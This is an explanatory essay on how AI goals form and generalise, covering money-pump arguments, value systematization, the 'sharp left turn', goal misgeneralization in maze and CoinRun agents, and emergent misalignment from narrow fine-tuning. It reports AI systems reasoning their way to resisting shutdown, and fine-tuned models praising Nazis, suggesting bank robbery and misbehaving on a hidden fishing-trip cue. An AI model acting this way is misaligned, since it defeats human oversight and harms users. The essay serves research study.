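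One of those two is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley describes an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it has no preference either before or after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

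A trader could try to exploit this gap by offering the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, then offering the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent has no preference against either swap, but making both would cost it a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if those preferences aren't circular, the agent knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

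Philosophers disagree about how strong money-pump arguments are. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds them compelling for three of the four axioms, including completeness. But he is concerned with what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will do. A system could use Thornley's policy whether or not a perfectly rational agent would need it.

The agent with two drives is a harder case for the policy, because it has a definite preference in each room. Suppose it swaps Y and 0.5 units for X in the red room. In the blue room, the trader offers Y back in exchange for X and another 0.5. Accepting would leave the agent with the Y it started with but 1 unit poorer, so the policy rules out the second swap and the agent pays only once. But the stronger drive in the blue room favours that swap, so something in the agent has to remember the earlier offer and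 override the drive. This requires some coordination between the drives, although much less than merging them into one goal.

### Reflection

An agent might also consolidate its goals by thinking about them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He sums up the idea as "grokking values", and his clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, such as that lying and killing are wrong, and come to see following them as a way to promote welfare.

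He thinks that systematization balances simplicity against conservatism, meaning the wish to keep existing values. Utilitarians care unusually strongly about simplicity, so they accept conclusions that most people reject. In other areas, people hardly systematize at all. For example, few feel any need for a theory of which foods they like.

Training could merge an AI's values into a broader one directly, through its bias towards simple solutions. Alternatively, a model could reason about how to trade off its goals in an unfamiliar situation, and further training could then build its conclusions into its parameters. Ngo worries that the broader value might leave out the parts that people wanted. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might merge these into the goal of gaining power over the world, and one that values morality and cooperation with other AIs might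 come to value benevolence towards all agents.

A commenter on the essay objects that an agent with several values has no reason to replace them with a simpler one that happens to generate them. The agent might use the simpler value as a quick guide, but it would keep checking the results against its original values. If two values conflicted, it could maximise their sum, u₁ + u₂.

Ngo replies that existing values are often too vague to sum. People who reject killing may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley towards one person instead of several, but disapprove of pushing someone onto the tracks to stop it. They may also believe that using a lever rather than their hands makes no moral difference. They have no settled procedure for such cases, and finding one may change how they understand the original values. This is a good reason to expect reflection to change an agent's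 values, but a weaker reason to expect them to become one, because an agent can clarify two values and keep both.

The agent with two drives shows what a compromise would look like. If it gives its values in the two rooms equal weight, it gets

value of X = (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

value of Y = (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5

With these values, the agent would no longer gain by swapping X and Y in either room, so the money pump would stop. If the agent spends two thirds of its time in red rooms and weights its values accordingly, X is worth 1.67 to it and Y 1.33, so it will choose X everywhere. In both cases, the agent has consistent trade-offs and still cares about both outcomes.

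The result depends on how the agent compares values across rooms, which its choices inside each room don't reveal. If the blue values were ten times larger, an equal compromise would put X at 6 and Y at 10.5, and the agent would choose Y everywhere. Someone who knew only the agent's choices inside each room could expect it to become consistent on reflection but couldn't predict which outcome it would favour.

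In safety terms, a compromise differs greatly from the outcome Ngo fears. A network that gives fixed weights to honesty and customer satisfaction will always have some reason to be honest. But if it decides that honesty matters only because it pleases customers, it will lie whenever a lie pleases them more. Ngo objects to some optimistic uses of shard theory because bargaining between shards could end this way, leaving some with almost no power.

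Ngo calls the idea speculative and expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than humans. Brains work with less capacity and less data than large networks, so they need simplicity more. Hubinger and colleagues also note that evolution selects genes that specify the brain only indirectly, which should favour compact designs, while training adjusts each parameter of a network directly. Ngo describes the opposite process too, in which values become more specific. If developers take a system that values acquiring resources and train it further in a setting where money is the only resource, that value could narrow to acquiring money.

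In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis describes how an agent could get from heuristics to an explicit objective. Training first produces many heuristics, each with a strength that helps settle conflicts between them. When the environment becomes too varied for these, training adds a general search procedure that can find actions to reach any target. The knowledge in the heuristics is not in a form that the search can use, so aiming the search directly at reward would waste all of it. The heuristics therefore set the search's targets at first.

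The agent later applies the search to its own mind. It imagines various situations, notes which heuristics respond and infers what each one tends to achieve. It can then pursue these aims deliberately and look for a more general aim behind several of them. Ruthenis's example is a man who grew up in a wealthy home and loves expensive cars and silk pillows. He concludes that he values status, and is now willing to trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

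The order of events can affect the goals that result. Someone who lives where spiders are rare, and enjoys pictures of them and facts about them, may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move to a country full of spiders and discover that they are afraid of them, they may decide that they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. If they had felt the fear from the start, they might never have concluded that they liked spiders. Some heuristics may also interfere with the reasoning itself, for example by blocking any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. These heuristics would gain extra influence over the resulting goals.

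Even in this model, the agent will not necessarily end up with one goal, because aims with nothing in common, such as a preference for certain fruits and an opinion about commas, may remain separate. Ruthenis expects the agent to end up with either a single objective or a much shorter list of broader ones.

The model also assumes that the search is separate from the heuristics, so that control can gradually shift from the heuristics to the search. A shard theorist can reply that planning may just be the heuristics running repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, as when a language model writes out a plan one word at a time. There would then be no separate planner to take over. The Sokoban network doesn't fit either view well, because it has a general planning procedure, but the parts that carry out the planning also create some of its preferences.

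### A high-level goal that uses other drives as tools

An agent could have one overall goal without losing its contextual drives. In a model proposed by the AI safety researcher Vivek Hebbar, the agent keeps context-specific drives as tools for a high-level goal and weighs them through explicit reasoning. For example, the purchasing network might aim to minimise total costs but keep a drive towards low prices, because low prices usually serve that aim. It might also keep a drive to follow managers' requests, because managers usually know which products last. It could handle most invoices by following whichever drive the situation activates. If a manager asked for an expensive supplier, it could work out which choice would cost less over the year.

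Ngo observes that utilitarians rarely calculate the effects of each action on everyone's welfare. They save time by storing intermediate goals, such as keeping promises, and pursuing these by default. He argues that a system with one broad value therefore need not be slower than a system with many specific ones, since it can reuse its calculations across many actions. The system with many values may be slower when its values clash, if it has no procedure for deciding between them.

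If a network worked this way, its routine behaviour would look like a collection of contextual drives. A researcher who examined its circuits while it processed ordinary invoices would find those drives and might miss the overall goal. One could test for the goal by giving the network the same choices with different amounts of time to reason. If its trade-offs became more consistent across contexts as it reasoned for longer, that would suggest reasoning brings the drives under a common standard. If longer reasoning only produced better arguments for whatever the local drive favoured, that would be evidence against the hierarchy.

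A general goal in an agent's reasoning may itself be a means to more specific goals. The commenter who disagreed with Ngo imagines an agent that cares about two people, Alice and Bob, and has the power to affect a whole country. It might aim to improve the economy because this would help them both. Anyone who read its plans would see a broad goal about the economy, but the agent would drop that goal if it stopped helping Alice and Bob.

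The drives could also be too strong for the reasoning to control. *Value Formation* describes heuristics that change which problems the search works on, steer it away from certain thoughts, or override its conclusions, as when someone jumps back from a sudden threat. An agent like this might endorse a single goal whenever it reflected, and make deliberate choices consistent with that goal, but still behave differently when one of its drives was strongly activated.

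### The sharp left turn

The arguments so far suggest that goals will become more general along with skills. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts otherwise. He expects AI systems at some point to start working well far outside the situations they were trained in, as humans reached the moon even though evolution never selected for rocket engineers. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and expects that the good behaviour developers trained into a system will not carry over in the same way.

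Soares imagines a team that trains AI systems in many games and simulations. The systems learn to let certain characters switch them off, avoid stripping their surroundings of resources, and answer moral questions correctly. When one of them later becomes much more generally capable, it can work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goals, and this reasoning overrides its trained acceptance of shutdown.

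According to Soares, the difference is that systems learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many kinds of training, and a simple logical structure lies behind those lessons. He compares this to a well that systems slide into from many directions. What a system uses its abilities for is a "free parameter" of the well, he argues, and nothing pulls that use as strongly towards what the developers want.

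Soares predicts that general reasoning will override shallow, separately trained habits, which supports consolidation in one respect. But his argument also weakens the inference that goals will consolidate because skills do. Skills can converge because there is a correct answer for partial rules to approximate, as in arithmetic. If a system's objective is a free parameter, its goals have nothing comparable to converge on. The system could have a single goal, a weighted compromise or several goals that depend on context, and it would still develop the same general capabilities.

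Soares's main example also fits plural goals quite well. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans developed drives for food, sex and much else. When they became clever enough to understand evolution, they invented condoms and kept enjoying food. Soares adds in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace these drives with the explicit aim of spreading their genes. So greater capability didn't convert human drives into evolution's objective. The example is weaker evidence that the drives won't merge with one another, but many of them survived a great increase in capability in the only species to have gone through such a change. Soares also thinks that humans have not slid very far into the well, so more capable systems might differ.

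The danger he describes doesn't require a single goal. If someone switches off the agent with two drives, it will get neither X nor Y, so both drives give it a reason to avoid being switched off in either room. A network with several contextual goals could resist shutdown or acquire resources in every context because doing so is useful for all of its goals. An observer who saw this consistent behavior might wrongly conclude that the network had only one goal.

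Others predict the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason is that recognising a good outcome is often easier than bringing it about, so a system might learn what people want before it can do much to achieve it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. If managers keep correcting the purchasing network as it takes on new kinds of work, they can shape its goals in those situations. If it works alone for months and learns only from whether its plans succeed, it will get better at carrying out plans, but it can't learn from success alone whether it was pursuing the right goals.

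## Experiments on the goals of small reinforcement-learning agents

If every door in training is red, a designer can test whether an agent seeks doors or red objects by using new levels that contain doors of other colors and red objects that aren't doors. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent in the new levels but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### Coins, cheese and keys

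The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simple video games in which a program keeps generating new levels, so memorising a few levels doesn't help. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

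In a maze game, an agent controlling a mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In another version, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, not counting mazes where the red line was in the way. Its training gave it no information about which choice was right, because the colour and the shape had always appeared together.

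The last game, keys and chests, separates a means from an end. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

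An agent with a low score might simply be incompetent, so Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path. One is that the agent is optimising some reward, and the other is that it follows an arbitrary rule. They count a low-scoring agent as misgeneralizing if, on average,

p(path | it optimises some reward) > p(path | it follows some arbitrary rule)

In a small grid world, this test put the probability that an agent was goal-directed at 0.9999 when the agent walked to the goal's old position, and at 0.07 when it got stuck after starting from a new square. But the test doesn't require the same reward to explain every path. A mouse that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others could pass it as easily as a mouse with one goal.

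The CoinRun agent was trained with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and so guides the actor's learning. The two learned different proxies. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 recorded cases and kept going right, away from the area the critic rated highest. Langosco and colleagues point out that these results do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. A rule such as "keep right and avoid obstacles" would be enough to produce this behaviour.

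### How much variety training needs

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, and a larger share reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to reach coins in any position. The failure was harder to fix in the maze. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in an increasingly large region around the corner, the mouse improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

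Counting the coins an agent collects can mislead us about what it pursues. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin could be somewhere other than its usual place. A baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, just by running into it. The small difference may come from the standard agent being better at staying alive.

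Later work explains why a few informative levels sometimes aren't enough. Suppose that one training maze in a hundred has its cheese away from the corner, and that reaching the cheese is worth 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training accepts any agent within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may accept this one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this result and propose judging agents by their worst levels instead:

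regret = best possible score in a level − the agent's score in that level

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in the ordinary mazes and 1 in the unusual one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary, a program that looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. The unusual mazes then become common in training until the mouse learns to handle them. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum, its average score on any mixture of the levels will be within the same margin of the best possible average.

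In their experiments, ordinary training on random levels needed about 10 per cent of the levels to be informative in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and in keys and chests, but only 1 per cent in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish. The 2 per cent from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The best regret method succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The informative levels had few chests, so the agent rarely scored well there by chance, and its low past scores led the method to underestimate its regret.

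Both kinds of training also need a correct reward in the unusual levels. This reward is easy to provide when the goal is cheese. For the purchasing network, someone would have to decide in advance what it should do when low prices and a manager's wishes conflict.

### Inside a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each with a different-sized region where the cheese could be placed. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the network trained with the cheese always within the top-right 5×5 squares. This network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory of earlier steps. Its input at each step is an image of the whole maze.

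They collected 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside that region and a "decision square" where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased.

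Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9 per cent. Mini and colleagues also emphasise the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. An agent that only minimised steps would ignore this distance, so they conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese. The evidence for this is weaker, because leaving the straight-line distance out reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Of 13 networks with different training regions, three showed no effect of this distance and one showed the opposite effect.

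A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activity of these channels with their activity in other mazes. The mouse's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position, but probably other information too. The contrast was smaller in a broader test covering every open square in 30 mazes, where move probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese's position differed and 0.88 per cent when it was the same.

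The researchers could also redirect the mouse by hand. They raised a single number in channel 55, out of 32,768 at that layer, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the typical probability of a correct step on the direct route there:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pₙ is the probability of the correct move at step n. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The edits were less effective further from the route to the top-right corner. The mouse sometimes ignored imaginary cheese in remote places, just as it ignored real cheese there.

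This comes much closer to a replaceable target than Taufeeque and colleagues' attempt to change which target the Sokoban network would fill next. The mouse used its existing navigation skills to reach a place that the researchers had chosen. But there were places they could not send it, mostly ones it had no reason to visit during training.

Mini and colleagues then edited the whole layer at once. They recorded its activity in a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference, the "cheese vector", while the mouse was choosing its moves. This made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. They made a similar "top-right vector" from a pair of mazes, one of which had an open path further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to that corner. Making both edits at once produced both effects. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing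 to draw the mouse to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing to keep it away from the corner.

### Several goals or a poor detector

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several contextual goals, including one for cheese and one for the corner. The training history partly supports this. A mouse that only went to the 5×5 region would often have missed the cheese, so pursuing the corner alone would not have earned full reward. Training rewarded going towards the corner from far away and towards the cheese from nearby, and the network seems to have learned both, roughly as shard theory predicts.

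Alternatively, the network may have one goal, reaching the cheese, and a poor way of working out where the cheese is. A detector biased heavily towards the top right would have worked in every training maze. Critics have asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it could be the network's estimate of the cheese's position. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, which supports their view. The vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, and a general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is.

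Errors in an agent's detectors can look like new goals. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes how VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, attacked and often killed a villager who stood still under tree leaves, because it mistook the villager for a tree. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but an agent whose only goal was to chop down trees would do the same if it made the same mistake.

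*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* identifies channels in the last convolutional layer of the maze network that act as signals to go up, right, down or left. In mazes like those in training, high activity in channel 121 means the way to the cheese is almost certainly up. At decision squares in other mazes, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time when this channel was highly active, but going up usually led it away from the cheese. Switching the channel off in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent.

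This is consistent with a network that is poor at detecting the way to the cheese. But channel 55 marks the cheese correctly in different parts of the maze, so the network seems to register where the cheese is and then lose or override that information before it outputs a move. The same analysis suggests that the last layers add up the outputs of many components, some favouring moves towards the cheese and others towards the corner. In a network that goes from picture to move in one pass, "the cheese is up" and "go up" may be the same signal, and we may be unable to tell whether it is a belief or a drive.

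### Tests that could separate the two readings

One test is whether the mouse trades off the two outcomes consistently. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 1 and the corner at 0.5, and both lose 5 per cent of their value with every step. If the cheese is a steps away and the corner b steps away, it should choose the cheese when

0.95ᵃ > 0.5 × 0.95ᵇ

which means when a − b is less than about 13.5. Moving the cheese closer to the corner without changing either number of steps should make no difference.

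The real mouse doesn't seem to behave like this. The number of steps to the corner didn't help predict its choice on its own. The best single predictor was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, although that distance doesn't itself make either one harder to reach. These are correlations, and two distances could matter together even if neither matters alone, but they are evidence against the mouse trading off cheese and corner at one fixed rate. We can't tell from them whether the mouse has contextual goals or a poor detector, because a goal or a detector could weaken as the cheese gets further from the corner.

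Researchers could also test whether they can change one influence without affecting the other. The combined edits to the cheese and top-right vectors are a good sign that the two influences are separable, but each edit may have changed how the network represented the maze. A better experiment would preserve the network's representation of the cheese's position and change only how strongly the network responds to it. If that made the mouse go directly to cheese anywhere in the maze, it would be evidence of a separate drive with adjustable strength. If researchers could redirect the mouse only by changing where the cheese appeared to be, the detector interpretation would be more plausible.

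Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested trade-offs on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with one target for some agents and two targets in successive stages for the rest. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. To test for coherence, they gave each object a score and assumed that

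p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores 1 point more than object B, the agent should choose A 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agents' choices to fit such scores, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

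The result is good evidence for a stable ranking of objects, but it doesn't show whether the ranking depends on context. Brown and Young pooled 100 attempts for each pair, so an agent that chose crosses over rings on the left of a maze and rings over crosses on the right could still get orderly scores on average. Finding this kind of reversal would require repeating the test with the objects in fixed positions. Orderly scores could also come from an agent whose only goal was to reach red crosses but which detected them imprecisely, because it might rank other objects by how much they looked like red crosses.

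### Whether varied training merges goals

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, more varied training mostly selected one goal. Levels that separated the coin from the end rewarded only reaching the coin, so training strengthened coin-seeking at the expense of running to the end. The agent got no reward for finding a broader goal that covered both. The selection was sometimes incomplete. Mini and colleagues found that even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region was less likely to reach cheese far from the corner.

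Brown and Young's two-stage agents are a better test of merging, because training rewarded each target in turn. Values from the first stage persisted after the second. They explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the current target's value to a fixed level. Here is a simplified version in which that level is 2 and the agent learns all features equally fast:

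| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 1, so the second stage only has to add 1 more, which it divides between "black" and "cross". The agent still prefers a red ring to a black one, even though its latest training was on black. The real agents also kept their old values, and they learned less about new features when the stages shared a feature.

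In this model, one set of scores covers both targets, which resembles the agent that always values X at 2 and Y at 1. The goals are consolidated only in the sense that the trade-offs between them are consistent. Brown and Young didn't examine whether the networks internally represent a single objective, and their agents show no sign of replacing "red" and "cross" with something more general. Their experiments cover only one type of network, one kind of maze and at most two stages of training.

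### From small agents to large models

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to illustrate that an AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the reward perfectly. The experiments support this well, because one clear example is enough to show that it can happen. They are much weaker evidence about how many goals a large model will have. The maze network has no memory of even its last move, so it can't detect that it treats cheese differently in different places or decide what to do about it. Experiments on it therefore can't test whether agents consolidate their goals through reflection. The features that agents learn to follow also vary between small experiments. Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young's usually followed shape over colour.

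*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies similar methods to a language model that has to reach a goal in a grid world. The model's performance varied with the difficulty of the grid but held up when the researchers changed the grid without changing its difficulty. Probes of the model's activity found a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. As the model reasoned, its activity carried less information about the map and more about the next move. If such a model moves past its goal, it may have misplaced the goal on its map, so researchers would need to check the map before concluding that the model was pursuing something else.

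## Experiments on how trained behaviour spreads in language models

If a language model's dispositions are separate local rules, training it to misbehave in one kind of task should not change its other behaviour. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning a trained model, which means briefly training it further on a small set of examples. The examples all show one kind of bad behaviour, and the researchers then ask the model about something else.

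### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that was neither requested nor disclosed. The model could have fitted every example by learning only to put security flaws in code. But it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

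Most of the model's answers were still ordinary. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6 per cent of the time on 48 that they had fixed in advance, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompt resembled the coding examples.

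Betley and colleagues used two controls. In one, the model learned from secure code written for the same requests, and it did not become broadly misaligned. In the other, the answers were identical to the original flawed ones, but the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model also behaved well on the standard questions, so the flawed code can't have caused the broad misalignment by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that intent made the difference, because someone who supplies flawed code to a teacher need not be malicious.

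Other groups have reproduced the basic effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. A model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it can't merely result from fine-tuning undoing that training. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues used dangerous medical advice to produce severe misalignment in smaller, openly available models.

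The result from the educational control has held up less well. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. This weakens the explanation in terms of intent, at least for that model, but not the finding that narrow training can have broad effects.

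### Shared directions and persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for what fine-tuning on bad advice had changed inside GPT-4o. They broke the model's activity down into features, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ranked 2.1 million of them by how much their activity rose after the fine-tuning. They then strengthened the top-ranked features one at a time in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

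The most powerful of these ten features is active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine are active on sarcasm, including long passages of joke advice.

Their explanation begins with the text that a model first learns from, which is full of characters, some of them villains. Representing a villain's character, and not just each line separately, helps the model predict what the villain will say next. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens this representation because a villain is more likely to give such advice, and the model picks up the villain's other habits as well.

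Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by rewarding incorrect answers instead of giving them examples to imitate. The models still became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer. This suggests that the misaligned disposition was already there and that training didn't have to specify it in detail. In their written reasoning, some models mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

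In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested more directly whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an unmodified model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's activity therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four subject areas and found that they largely shared a few directions. Removing those directions from the model's activity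 throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the unmodified model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. This is strong causal evidence, although it comes from one model.

### How the effect fades with distance

The persona account might suggest that fine-tuning switches the whole model to a bad character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is more local. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the activity of the original model:

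distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt and the average training prompt

After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further away. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and data set was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was close to zero.

In the three data sets of bad advice, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. This might explain part of the correlation, but it doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no such pattern.

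Li and colleagues also found that the form of the data mattered. When they rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. Earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice develop very similar internal directions for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to either. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

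So there may be several shared directions, each covering a family of data sets. The gradual decline with distance also resembles the behaviour of the agent with two drives, whose preference for X weakens as a room shares fewer features with the red one. Li and colleagues also claim that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona, because models that they only instructed to be evil showed no consistent decline. That comparison is less convincing, because the correlation for the instructed models averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

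Changing the training method can also reverse the direction of change inside the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 models, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, moved the model's activity towards a misaligned persona, while training all the parameters moved it away. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models' apparent near-immediate recovery after a few good examples was mainly due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

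### The general solution and the narrow one

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can fit the examples by learning to give bad advice about everything or only about medicine, because the examples cover no other subject. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared these two solutions. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, the broad and narrow solutions correspond to different directions in the model's activity, and fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. Soligo and colleagues report that the broad solution achieves a lower loss, which they give as one reason fine-tuning learns it.

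This result is the most direct evidence that training favours general dispositions. A narrow disposition would fit every training example, yet the model learns a broader one. The compression argument predicts this, since an unconditional tendency is simpler than the same tendency with a condition attached.

Nadaf's results support the same conclusion. Removing the shared persona directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. This suggests that a narrow rule was not easy to learn, because the model did not learn one even when it was prevented from becoming broadly misaligned. However, the intervention may also have damaged something the model needed to learn a narrow rule. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than the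 subjects' separate effects would predict when combined, which fits the idea that varied training favours general dispositions.

However, separate dispositions may not have merged here. If the model already represents reckless speakers in general, fine-tuning only has to strengthen that representation. Limiting the recklessness to medicine would require learning something extra. The broad solution might be harder to learn in a network that started without this representation.

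Experiments without fine-tuning support this reading. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 16 examples of narrow bad behaviour in the prompt led models to give broadly misaligned answers 1 to 24 per cent of the time, depending on the model and subject. The models' parameters did not change, so the examples must have drawn on a disposition the models already had. Earlier training may have formed that disposition by combining many portrayals of villains, but none of these experiments observed this happening.

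### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

In the experiments so far, nothing in the training data would have taught the model to limit its bad behaviour to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues instead linked the bad behaviour to one topic by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

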